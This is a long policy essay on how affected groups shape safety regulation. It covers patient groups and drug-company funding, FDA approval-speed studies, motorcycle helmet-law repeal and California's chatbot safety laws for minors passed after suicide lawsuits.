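The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), distinguished descriptive from substantive representation. Descriptive representatives resemble the people they stand for, as a blind lobbyist resembles blind pedestrians. Substantive representatives act in those people's interests and respond to their wishes, which a sighted engineer might do better than a blind lobbyist.

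Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, argued in 1999 that descriptive representation is especially useful in two situations. One is when a history of mistrust makes it hard for a group's members to communicate with outsiders, as it did between people with AIDS and the researchers who ran trials. The other is when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that an issue is too new for anyone to have worked out clear positions. A representative must then rely on her own experience. Quiet cars were such an issue in 2003, when blind people noticed a hazard that carmakers and regulators had missed.

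By 2019 the blind organizations had clear positions, but they disagreed. The NFB and the ACB are both organizations *of* blind people in the UN committee's sense, while The Seeing Eye, a guide dog school, provides a service *for* them. Giving priority to organizations of blind people would have led NHTSA to put less weight on The Seeing Eye's position, but it would not have settled whether to follow the NFB or the ACB.

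Leaders also never fully resemble the people they speak for. The leaders of the AIDS movement had the same disease as poor women who injected drugs, but often had little else in common with them. Grossman (2015), in *The FDA and the Rise of the Empowered Patient*, warns the FDA not to assume that the leaders of disease organizations represent all their members. He adds that an agency with limited resources may neglect diseases whose patients cannot support an effective organization.

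### Which members get the effort

Strolovitch (2006), in *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?*, found that national organizations for marginalized groups were substantially less active on issues affecting their worse-off members than on those affecting their better-off members.

Strolovitch's evidence, described in *Thinking Intersectionally about the Relationship between Economic and Political Power*, came from a survey of 286 organizations in 2000 and interviews with officers at 40 groups. She asked each organization how active it had been on four policy issues, from 1 ("not active") to 5 ("very active"), and chose the issues according to whom they affected.

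| People affected | Issue for women's organizations | Issue for economic justice organizations |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | Social Security | Social Security |
| Members in general | Violence against women | Welfare reform |
| A better-off subgroup | Affirmative action in higher education | Minimum wage |
| A worse-off subgroup | Welfare reform | Public funding for reproductive health services |

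Women's organizations were far more active on affirmative action, which mainly affects women who go to college, than on welfare reform, which affects poor women. Organizations were generally more active on issues affecting better-off subgroups, even when the worse-off subgroup's issue affected more people. This pattern held after Strolovitch controlled for other possible explanations.

The most extreme result came from the 66 economic justice organizations. Only eight had done anything about public funding for reproductive health services, although many of the people they represented were poor women. The average score across all 66 was 1.16. If the 58 inactive groups each scored 1, the eight active groups averaged only about 2.3, so even they made little effort.

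Many officers assumed that another organization would handle the issue, or that gains for members in general would eventually reach the worst-off. They did not usually describe their priorities as a choice to favor better-off members. The director of one economic justice group said that it sometimes signed on to such campaigns but called them "other people's stuff". No group takes on poor women's problems if women's groups also treat them as someone else's responsibility.

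Coalitions let several organizations share an issue that none regards as its own. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Can Advocacy Groups Speak for the Most Disadvantaged?* reports that groups were somewhat more likely to use coalitions for their worse-off members' issues, but put less money and energy into them than into other coalitions. Groups were also more likely to go to court for better-off members. Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, is more hopeful that coalitions can help such groups represent people with several disadvantages.

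These scores are limited evidence because the organizations rated themselves, and the scores measure effort rather than results. The scores also depend on which issues the study chose. An economic justice group might avoid abortion because it divides potential supporters, not because the group overlooks poor women. One director told Strolovitch that focusing on economics was the way to win over white men. But the study covered 22 issues, and abortion politics cannot explain why women's organizations neglected welfare reform. LSE's *How interest group advocacy is shaped by state policy environments* describes a later survey of more than 200 groups in 14 states, which also found that most had no issue on their agendas that specifically concerned members with several disadvantages.

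Safety campaigns can produce similar results, although none of these issues was a product safety requirement. For example, AIDS activists won an early-access program for ddI that shut out almost all poor patients.

Some organizations try to correct the bias by adopting rules that put worse-off members' issues on the agenda, recruiting those members as staff and directors, or working closely with local groups that know them better. Strolovitch calls this "affirmative advocacy". She found that many groups practiced it, but her summary does not measure how much difference each method made.

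Members may also have little control because they provide little of the money. Nonprofit Quarterly's *In Whose Interest* reports on a survey that about 368 national advocacy groups answered. Most of the groups considered a financial contribution the main requirement for membership, yet they received most of their funding from foundations and major donors.

### Drug companies and patient groups

Patient groups can get money from companies whose products they want regulators to approve. The number of large American nonprofits focused on a disease grew from 400 in the early 1990s to more than 1,000 in 2003, according to Grossman, and some of the new groups relied on drug companies.

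*Drug Money*, a 2016 investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, examined groups that advised the FDA on its user-fee agreement with industry. Drug companies pay these fees to have their products reviewed, and the agreement, renewed every five years, also sets terms for the reviews. The law required the FDA to negotiate with the industry but only to consult patients and consumers. The FDA held 70 negotiating sessions with companies and six discussions with other groups.

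Of the 42 groups in those discussions, at least 39 (93%) had received money from drug companies, and at least 15 had people from drug or biotechnology companies on their governing boards. The National Health Council, which calls itself a united voice for people with chronic diseases, got 77% of its funding from the industry. Its chief executive, Marc Boutin, told POGO that the council always spoke from patients' perspective and that patient groups held 11 of its 21 board seats. He also acknowledged that most patient groups have relationships with industry.

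The 93% figure does not describe patient groups in general, because the FDA had let in anyone from several categories who signed up, including doctors' associations and a consulting firm. In a broader survey published in 2017, Rose and colleagues found that 67% of 245 patient organizations had received money from industry. Of the 160 that gave enough detail, 12% got more than half their income from industry. Both counts are about ten years old.

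#### What the public can see

American drug companies must disclose in a public database what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, but not what they pay patient groups. Nonprofits' public tax returns generally leave out donors' names, but the donor's own records can show who received the money. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) learned from a tax filing by PhRMA, the industry's main lobbying group, that PhRMA had given the National Health Council $1.2 million in 2014.

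Disclosure at FDA meetings was also uneven. At a public forum on the user-fee agreement in August 2016, the moderator encouraged members of the public to mention relevant financial interests but did not ask the invited panelists to. Boutin praised the agreement without mentioning that drug companies belonged to and funded his organization. A spokeswoman later called this a rare departure from his usual practice.

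Individual speakers can have financial ties as well. When an FDA panel considered a drug for low sexual desire in women in 2015, the drug's maker had paid at least six of the public speakers to be there, according to a Vox report that POGO cites. A consultant who prepared patients to testify told POGO that companies sometimes paid for the patients' travel and hotels. Abola and Prasad examined meetings of the FDA's cancer drug panel from 2009 to 2014 and found that about 30% of public speakers disclosed a financial tie.

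A company that pays for patients to travel and testify can choose whom to bring, and it has little reason to bring patients whom its drug did not help. Paid travel does not make testimony false, and a sick person may be unable to attend without it.

### Three explanations for agreement

Funded groups often agree with their funders, for at least three possible reasons. The money may change a group's position. The company may seek out and fund groups that already agree with it. Or the patients may want the treatment for their own reasons and would support it with or without a grant.

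| Explanation | Before the first grant | Similar groups without grants | After the grants stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The group may disagree with the company | Agree less often | Agreement may fade |
| Selection | The group already agrees | Agree less often | The group still agrees but has less money to campaign |
| Shared interest | The group already agrees | Agree about as often | The group still agrees |

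Company funding can mislead a regulator by changing which groups attend a hearing, even if no group changes its mind. Suppose 50 patient groups favor approving a drug and 50 oppose it. Without funding, one group in five can afford to attend, so ten from each side appear. If the company pays for 40 of the supportive groups to attend, the panel hears from those 40, two other supporters and ten opponents. The share of attending groups in favor rises from 50% to 81%.

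The available evidence does not distinguish well between these explanations. In a 2017 study of organizations that had commented on federal guidelines to limit opioid prescribing, Lin and colleagues found that those funded by opioid makers were more likely to oppose the guidelines than those without industry funding. The money may have changed the groups' positions, or companies may have chosen groups that already held those positions. The pattern could also reflect a shared interest, if companies mainly funded groups for people in chronic pain, who had their own reasons to fear losing their medicine.

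About 8% of patient organizations in the survey by Rose and colleagues reported feeling pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests. This suggests that open pressure is uncommon, but leaders may not notice subtler influence or may not want to admit it. A group can also avoid conflict without being asked, for example by saying nothing about a donor's prices.

Industry funding does not explain every position that patient groups take. AIDS activists wanted faster access to experimental drugs while fighting the companies that made them. The National Organization for Rare Disorders opposed the bill to let companies sell drugs conditionally on less evidence, even though it takes money from many drug companies. In 2016, those companies paid $10,000 to $25,000 a year to sit on its corporate council. One of the ALS organizations that campaigned for AMX0035 had itself helped fund the drug's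 trial.

Better evidence would require dated records of grants and of the positions groups took. Researchers could then check whether a group's position changed after its first grant, or after a company stopped funding it for an unrelated reason, such as abandoning research on a disease. They could also compare funded and unfunded groups for the same disease. The most revealing issues would be those on which patients and companies have opposing interests, especially prices, because patients who share a company's interest in getting a drug approved still have no reason to want it to be expensive.

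### Disclosure and other sources of money

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but it works only if the rules cover the relevant payments. Mandeville and colleagues (2019) studied patient organizations that advised NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service should fund. Of 53 organizations, 38 had recently taken money from the maker of a treatment under review or of a competing product. NICE's committees knew about less than a quarter of these interests, largely because NICE's policy did not require groups to disclose most of the rest.

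Even with complete disclosure, a committee would know only that a group had taken money, not whether the money had changed the group's position. If it discounted every funded group, it might ignore nearly all organized patients. A committee can avoid some of this problem by asking for information it can check, such as a patient survey with its questions, response rate and funding attached.

Many patient groups rely on their own safeguards against donor influence. The Cancer Support Community refuses corporate gifts that depend on its taking a position, and the National Health Council gives patient groups a majority on its board. Such rules can prevent an explicit bargain, but a company can still choose to fund groups whose positions it already likes. A board majority is also weaker protection if the patient groups that hold it depend on the same donors.

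Public funding reduces groups' dependence on company money. Germany requires its public health insurers to support patients' self-help groups, and the EU gives grants to some of the organizations that represent the public in standard-setting. But a group that relies on public money may hesitate to criticize the government that provides it. Researchers have studied how many groups take money from companies much more than they have studied whether public funding changes groups' positions.

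The FDA also gives patients seats on its panels. In 1991, in response to AIDS activists, it added a patient representative to its panel for HIV drugs. Cancer panels followed in 1996, and the representatives gained full voting rights that year, Grossman reports. A voting representative does not need a company to pay for the trip, but the agency chooses the representative, and one person cannot reflect the disagreements among thousands of patients.

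For public testimony, the FDA could pay speakers' travel costs itself and choose some speakers at random from the drug's trial participants. The panel would then be more likely to hear from patients who had stopped taking the drug or had not benefited. It would still miss those who had died or were too sick to speak, so it would have to rely on the trial results to learn what had happened to them.

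## How much difference organization makes

Patients vote on FDA panels and blind pedestrians have argued their case to NHTSA, but taking part does not show that a group changed the outcome. Histories of successful campaigns do not show it either, because failed campaigns leave fewer laws, court files and memoirs behind, so historians find fewer of them. Suppose 200 groups campaign for a new requirement and 20 succeed, a success rate of 10%. If historians write about 18 of the successes and nine of the 180 failures, their readers will see 27 campaigns with a success rate of 67%.

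Even a complete record could mislead, because strong groups may form where change was coming anyway. Suppose regulators ignore campaigns and adopt a rule for 70% of hazards that have a workable remedy and 10% of those that do not. People are more likely to organize when they can see a remedy, so suppose that 80 of 100 hazards with a group have a workable remedy, compared with 20 of 100 hazards without a group. Regulators will then adopt rules for 58 of the hazards with a group and 22 of those without. Hazards with a group will be more than twice as likely to get a rule, even though the groups had no effect.

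A simple comparison can also understate what groups achieved. Some groups form because officials have ignored their members for years, so they start with worse odds than most.

Researchers try to avoid these problems by comparing many cases, including cases where nobody organized. They have studied the FDA most closely, because it decides on hundreds of drugs under one set of laws, for diseases whose patients range from very well organized to unorganized.

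### An agency that can wait

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter published the best-known of these comparisons in 2002, in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*. It starts from a theory of why a regulator delays. Approving a dangerous drug damages the FDA's reputation, and withdrawing the drug later doesn't repair the damage. Waiting lets reviewers learn more, but patients and journalists blame the agency for the delay.

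Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, sets out the mathematics of a similar model. The harm that reviewers have observed by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*)

Here *μ* is the drug's true danger, *z*(*t*) is random variation and *σ* is the size of that variation. The larger *σ* is, the longer reviewers need to tell a dangerous drug from an unlucky run of results. The agency should approve the drug once the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its reputation and the value of waiting to learn more.

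A simplified example shows what pressure does in such a model. Suppose a new drug has a 10% chance of a hidden danger, approving a dangerous drug costs the agency 100 points of reputation, and each month of review has a 20% chance of exposing the danger if there is one. The first month of review is then worth

0.10 × 0.20 × 100 = 2 points

If the reviewers find nothing, they have less reason to suspect the drug, so the value of another month of review falls to about 1.6 points and keeps falling. An agency that loses half a point for each month of delay stops reviewing after seven months. If a patient group and the newspapers raise that loss to one point, it stops after four.

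The model predicts that organized patients will get a faster decision and so receive the drug three months sooner, but the chance that it has a hidden danger will be 4.4% instead of 2.3%. Whether they are better off depends on how sick they are and how well the drug works.

### Evidence from drug reviews

Carpenter tested the theory on 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed from 1977 to 2000. He used duration analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how various factors lengthened or shortened the time to approval. Drugs won approval sooner when the richest organization for the disease they treated had more money and when the disease received more news coverage. The number of organizations also mattered, but having more of them did not always mean faster approval. Party control of the government had no detectable effect.

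Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002) reports Carpenter's observation that the FDA took longer to approve drugs for asthma than for arthritis, even though asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays. He attributed this to arthritis patients being older and more politically active, while asthma patients tended to be younger and poorer.

*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) extended the analysis to 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, including many that the FDA had not approved. Leaving out drugs still under review makes reviews look faster than they are, because a drug still waiting after 40 months has an approval time of at least 40 months. The researchers took the number of disease organizations and their budgets from a directory of associations, and measured news coverage by stories in the *Washington Post*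 in the years up to a drug's submission.

A drug for a disease with 289 more stories than another (one standard deviation) was predicted to be approved 8.7 months sooner. This is a large difference, since approved drugs took 24.6 months on average. As in the earlier study, party control of the White House and Congress made no detectable difference, and neither did the ideology of the committees that oversaw the FDA.

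The link between an organization's wealth and faster approval was weaker than in 2002, and it appeared only for diseases that already had many drugs. The researchers think the first drug for a disease satisfies some patients and so reduces the pressure for the next one. In their simpler models, approval took about two months longer for the tenth drug than for the first, though this gap disappeared when they controlled for broad types of disease. A permanent body such as the American Heart Association may keep up the pressure after others lose interest.

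The strongest result concerns news coverage, not organization. A patient group can generate stories, but so can a celebrity's illness or a frightening epidemic. The FDA may also approve drugs for serious diseases faster for medical reasons. Carpenter's 2002 study found faster approval of drugs for diseases with longer hospital stays, which he found reassuring. The 2004 analysis controlled for how deadly and how common each disease was, but the figures were rough, and about 35% of the sample was lost because they were missing.

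These studies also measure how fast the FDA applied its standard of proof, not whether the standard changed. A well-organized group could speed up a review by many months without changing any requirement.

Staffing is another rival explanation. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 people the FDA added. At that rate, about 260 extra staff would save as much time as the 289 extra stories. But the relationship can't stay linear for long. The FDA's drug center grew by about 1,350 people between 1981 and 2005, which at the same rate would have shortened reviews by almost four years, more time than most reviews took.

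Part of the staffing effect may itself result from organizing. The FDA hired many of its new reviewers with the user fees that drug companies began paying under a 1992 law. According to the economist Mary Olson (2002), AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies had all complained about delay before Congress passed the law. A study that holds staffing constant will miss whatever influence these groups had through staffing.

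### When a patient group and a large company both win

Large companies also get faster approval. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest firms in the 2004 sample but only 15% of those from small ones. The usual explanation is capture, meaning that an industry has gotten the regulator to serve its interests.

Carpenter and colleagues found that spending on lobbying had no consistent effect on how quickly companies' drugs were approved. Foreign companies, which cannot legally contribute to American election campaigns, won approval about two months sooner than domestic ones. The researchers attributed 30 to 55% of large companies' advantage in approval speed to familiarity, because reviewers know more about a company that has submitted many drugs before. They attributed another 15 to 20% to large companies' tendency to have drugs for conditions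 with strong patient groups and a lot of news coverage. *Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of 839 applications, points to prestige instead. Companies with higher scientific status got faster approval, and status in unrelated fields helped them more than status in the drug's own field.

A decision that pleases both a patient group and a large company is therefore poor evidence that the company controls either the agency or the group. But the statistics don't rule out that companies influence patients. The researchers suggest that large firms may be better at allying with patient organizations, or may create their own.

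### Approvals just before a deadline

The 1992 user-fee law gave the FDA money and required it to decide on 90% of applications by their deadlines, which were six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later ten, for the rest. The deadlines were meant to help politically organized patients, among others.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions clustered at the deadline. If a priority drug was still under review in its sixth month, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve it that month as it had been in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to a twelfth of this peak, which did not exist before the law.

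Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of getting a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 3.3 times as high, and their odds of leaving the market for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The researchers suspect that hurried reviewers skimped on the last stage, when they settle the label and the plan for managing risks. If so, the rush harmed some of the patients the law was meant to help. The researchers add that the benefits of faster access could still outweigh the harm.

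FDA economists have disputed this finding since 2008, when Carpenter published an earlier version that put the rate of severe safety problems at 14% for drugs approved near a deadline and 3% for others. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter admitted to some of them while pointing out errors in the agency's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* gives his corrected rates as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

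Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so small corrections could change the result. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reanalyzed the later study with corrected data and additional controls, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Such comparisons can mislead because a drug with worrying results may take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, even if nobody rushed. But the comparison group included drugs that took longer still, which weakens that explanation. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, add that most of the easily quantified information in a review does not predict later safety problems. Extra time might therefore have made no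 difference if reviewers had only the same data, but it could have helped if they had used it to ask for more.

The pile-up at the deadline is well established, but harm from it is not. Carpenter attributes some of the pressure to patient groups. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) quotes him as saying that they weigh in as a deadline approaches, along with investors and financial analysts.

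### Faster approval without activists

In *The Political Economy of ‘Innovative’ Drug Regulation in the Neo-Liberal Era*, Davis and Abraham (2013) attribute the change at the FDA mostly to drug companies and to governments that wanted less regulation. They reject the view that patients drove it.

Davis and Abraham's strongest evidence comes from Europe. In Britain, the drug industry complained to Margaret Thatcher's government about slow approvals, and the government set up a new agency funded entirely by companies' fees. Between 1989 and 1993, the time to process a new drug fell from 154 working days to 67. Sweden cut its approval times by more than half in the same years, and Germany halved its own by 1996. Davis and Abraham found no sign that patients had demanded the reforms in Britain or Sweden, and little in Germany.

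In the United States, too, the push for speed began before the AIDS protests. In 1981 an adviser to President Reagan told the FDA to change its attitude toward the industry. New rules in 1985 let companies submit summaries instead of individual patients' records, a change FDA managers expected to shorten reviews by six months. Managers also seem to have wanted high annual approval totals. From 1980 to 1985, 30% of approvals for innovative drugs came in December, and in 1985 alone more than half did, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year.

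The FDA reviewed AZT in three and a half months, more than a year before ACT UP surrounded its headquarters. When the protesters arrived, the agency had no new AIDS drug applications to delay, which Davis and Abraham call a bitter irony.

Companies also shaped the details of the rule that followed the 1988 protest. They got it extended beyond life-threatening diseases to severely debilitating ones such as arthritis, a much larger market. The FDA had proposed requiring companies to run further studies after approval, but the studies became voluntary after the industry objected.

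This is strong evidence that activism was not necessary for faster approval, but it does not show that activism made no difference. Davis and Abraham accept that patients' demands contributed, though less than the epidemic itself, to the 1987 rules on treatment with unapproved drugs and to the FDA's decision to let people import such drugs for their own use. The industry was at first ambivalent about these measures because it feared they would distract the FDA from speeding up approvals in general, so company pressure is a poor explanation for why patients got them.

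Davis and Abraham also try to explain the overall trend in review times, while Carpenter tries to explain the differences between diseases. A government that favors deregulation can speed up all reviews, but that would not explain why drugs for one disease are reviewed faster than drugs for another in the same year. Industry may have driven most of the overall trend, while patients and the press affected which drugs were reviewed fastest.

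Activists and David Kessler, who led the FDA when it issued the accelerated approval rule in 1992, have disputed who deserves credit for the rule. Activists, companies and some government scientists were already asking the FDA to rely on surrogate endpoints in the late 1980s, before Kessler took office in 1990. But only the agency could issue the rule, and under Kessler it had already approved ddI based on CD4 counts in 1991. Activists therefore have a good claim to credit for pressing the idea, as Kessler does for acting on it. This history doesn't show what would have happened under a different commissioner or with a less vocal movement.

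### Research money and comments on rules

In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Best tracked federal research spending on 53 diseases over 19 years to see what disease groups achieve when they ask for money instead of faster decisions. Each additional $1,000 that groups spent on lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more in federal research funding for their disease the next year. Because she followed the same diseases over time, permanent differences between them, such as how deadly they are, cannot easily explain the result. But a promising discovery could explain it if it attracted both lobbyists and research money.

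Best also found effects on people outside the successful groups. As advocates compared diseases by research dollars per death, officials came to think of funding as something they owed to patients, not only to science. Funding then depended more on whether the public considered the patients deserving. This put people with lung cancer at a disadvantage, because others often blame them for smoking.

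Research funding is easier to win than a safety requirement, because it doesn't force any company to redesign a product. For requirements, the closest large comparison is *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee. It covers almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules, mostly about labor and transportation, and compares each proposed rule with the final one. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not appear to do the same for other commenters.

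The Yackees studied rules that drew relatively few comments, so their finding may not apply to a prominent dispute. They also looked only at what happened after an agency had published a proposal. An affected group that persuades Congress to order a rule, as the parents did with rear-view cameras, has made its largest gain before the comment period begins. The quiet-car rule followed the same pattern. Carmakers won changes after the proposal, while the blind groups mostly kept what the statute already required.

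### Motorcyclists against helmet laws

In all these studies, success means getting what a group wants, but a group at risk may want less protection. In 1966 Congress let the Department of Transportation withhold highway money from states that did not require motorcyclists to wear helmets. By 1975, 47 states required all riders to wear them. Motorcyclists fought the laws through the American Motorcyclist Association and through state groups called ABATE, originally short for A Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments. In 1976 Congress removed the penalty, and within about four years 28 states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders.

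The riders had the advantages that, in Olson's theory, help a group organize. Many already belonged to clubs, and the law inconvenienced them every time they rode. Helmets benefit the small number of riders who will crash, and those riders do not know in advance who they are.

Helmets reduce a rider's risk of dying in a crash by about 42% and of head injury by about 69%, according to a 2008 Cochrane review of studies. The effect of repeal on a whole state is harder to measure. In July 2000, Florida stopped requiring helmets for riders aged 21 and over who had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. NHTSA counted 515 motorcyclist deaths in the three years before the change and 933 in the three years after, a rise of 81%. Deaths also rose by 48% nationwide, because motorcycling was becoming more popular.

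If Florida had followed the national trend, it would have had about 762 deaths. The actual number was 22% higher. Some of that excess may reflect faster growth in riding. But the national total includes Texas and other states that had recently weakened their own laws, which biases the comparison in favor of repeal.

The results were more mixed in Michigan, which relaxed its helmet law in 2012. Carter and colleagues reported in 2017 that helmet use among riders in crashes fell from 93% to 71%. The share of these riders who died hardly changed, at a little over 3%. But among those treated at trauma centers, the share with head injuries rose from 43% to 50%.

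Riders reply that they are risking their own heads. This is a serious argument, similar to the one made by patients who ask for unproven drugs. It is weaker where other people pay for the rider's care, and the insurance Florida requires of riders without helmets would not cover a long hospital stay after a brain injury. The argument also does not change the measured effects of helmet laws. Officials changed the helmet requirement after hearing from motorcyclists, and in Florida the change likely led to more deaths.

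### Conditions for success

The case histories suggest five conditions that help a group get the requirement it wants. Each has at least one case that limits it.

| Condition | Case in its favor | Case that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A repeatable test | NHTSA dropped the rising pitch for quiet cars because it could not test it reliably | Web pages have precise tests, and most fail them |
| A cheap remedy | Falling prices made it easier to require rear-view cameras | NHTSA required cameras although the cost exceeded the counted benefits |
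| An industry that wants one uniform rule | Carmakers helped pass the quiet-car law to avoid separate state rules | NHTSA refused the choice of alert sounds that carmakers and the NFB both wanted |
| A body with power to act | Congress ordered new airbag tests, and NHTSA wrote them | The Justice Department could set a web standard but took 14 years |
| A group that outlasts the process | The NFB campaigned from 2003 until NHTSA issued its rule in 2016 | MADD dates from 1980 and still has no rule on impaired-driving detectors |

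For performance standards, the best-supported factor is whether a repeatable test exists. Vehicle standards must be objective, so a demand that nobody can test is unlikely to succeed, no matter who supports it, as MADD has found with impaired-driving detectors. A test makes a requirement possible but does not ensure compliance.

A remedy's low cost matters less than it seems to, because Congress can decide in advance that the cost is acceptable, as it did with cameras and wheelchair lifts. But cost probably affects how hard an industry fights such a law, and so whether a group can get it passed.

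The Yackees' results support the third condition most directly, since agencies moved toward what businesses asked for. An affected group has a much better chance at the comment stage if it can find a version of its demand that companies prefer to the alternatives. But companies will join an alliance like the one behind the quiet-car law only while they fear something worse.

An agency's power to act is less useful without staff and a reason to hurry. Carpenter's staffing estimate suggests that a group may gain as much by getting an agency more reviewers as by criticizing its delays. A lawsuit can give the agency a reason to hurry, as it probably did for cameras, but it may also push an unprepared agency into issuing an empty rule, like the one on truck drivers' training.

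Persistence is the hardest of the five to judge. Nearly every successful campaign lasted for years, but so did the agencies' procedures, and a group that gave up after two years would rarely appear in the histories. Persistence clearly lets a group defend a requirement after winning it. The NFB objected when the Justice Department postponed its web rule in 2026, and motorcyclists' groups campaigned in Florida and Michigan decades after their first victory in Congress.

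## Affected groups and rules for AI products

NHTSA finished its quiet-car rule 13 years after blind people began to campaign, and could do so only once it had a repeatable test. Parents whose children died after confiding in chatbots got a first state law within about a year of the first prominent lawsuit, although there was no agreed way to test a chatbot for the danger. The laws they have helped win so far mostly require companies to take reasonable precautions and let them decide how to measure those precautions.

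### From lawsuits to a first law

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had found months of his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee that September.

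OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death and told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it did, other replies may have been dangerous. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents families, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

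The companies changed their products before any court or legislature required it. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI closed open-ended chats to users under 18 that November. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed, but federal regulators had also begun asking chatbot companies about risks to children that September, and Character.AI cited regulators' questions as a reason for its decision.

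California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, passed in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. Companies must have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

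Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, before Adam Raine died, so the Raines cannot have prompted it. Garcia more plausibly influenced it, because she had sued three months before it was introduced and campaigned for it.

An early version of the bill went further, requiring independent audits and a count of how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide with a user, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law instead requires companies to report, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. Referrals are a less direct measure of harm than the count lawmakers dropped, because an increase could mean either that more users are in distress or that companies have become better at noticing it.

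Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day. In his veto message, reprinted in a California Legislature analysis, he wrote that he wanted to protect children without a law that would "effectively ban" their use of the technology. He promised to work on another bill the next year.

### What Adam's Law changed

OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had each proposed a ballot measure on the subject. Common Sense Media (2026) announced in January that it and OpenAI had merged their measures. The legislature then passed its own bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. In the California Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*, the legislators who wrote the bill credit families with years of advocacy. The release also quotes the Raines' support. Newsom signed the law on September 10, 2026. A photograph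 in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine among the lawmakers that day, holding a picture of her son.

The families were clearly heard, and the requirement changed, but lawmakers weakened the bill as they revised it. An earlier draft would have made companies ensure that a chatbot posed no "unreasonable risk" of certain harms to a minor, and would have let families seek punitive damages. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) publishes beside the drafts, does neither. Gizmodo reports that amendments shortly before the vote narrowed when families could sue, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was involved.

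The table shows which protections for minors companies must provide and which remain voluntary or pending.

| Status in early December 2026 | Protections for minors |
|---|---|
| In force in California | A protocol on suicide and self-harm; for known minors, break reminders and limits on sexual content |
| Enacted, starting July 2027 | Risk assessments before release, time limits, parental controls and measures against harmful replies |
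| Enacted, starting 2029 | Independent audits, at first only of companies with revenue of at least $500 million |
| A company's own choice | OpenAI's study and quiet hours for teenagers; Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors |
| Pending | Federal bills; orders that families and states want from the courts |

California's switch from SB 243 to Adam's Law may leave a gap in protections for minors. Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and deletes SB 243's special protections for known minors, but most of its own protections start six months later.

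Some descriptions also make the law sound stricter than it is. Lecher (2026) writes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Under the law's text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat can instead give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The company must tell a parent, where practicable, if it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

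Enforcement is stronger than in the web accessibility cases. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost $50 million. Children who suffer actual harm from certain violations, or their parents, can also sue for damages and a court order.

### A test without a passing mark

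Adam's Law limits children to one hour per chatbot session and two hours a day by default, and only a parent can change these limits. The law also requires "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of chatbot behavior, from encouraging self-harm to excessive flattery, but sets no numerical limit on how often a chatbot may give a dangerous answer.

A company must assess the risks before it releases a chatbot, but it chooses which evaluations to use. It must describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and name any child safety experts who helped. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. It must also take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds, but the chatbot doesn't need a minimum score to be released. The later audits check whether the company has followed its policies and the law, and they don't require a minimum score for the chatbot's answers either.

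The law does say who must take part in one test. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must test their safety controls with representative samples of children and parents. This test measures whether people can find and use the controls, and the law sets no passing mark for it either.

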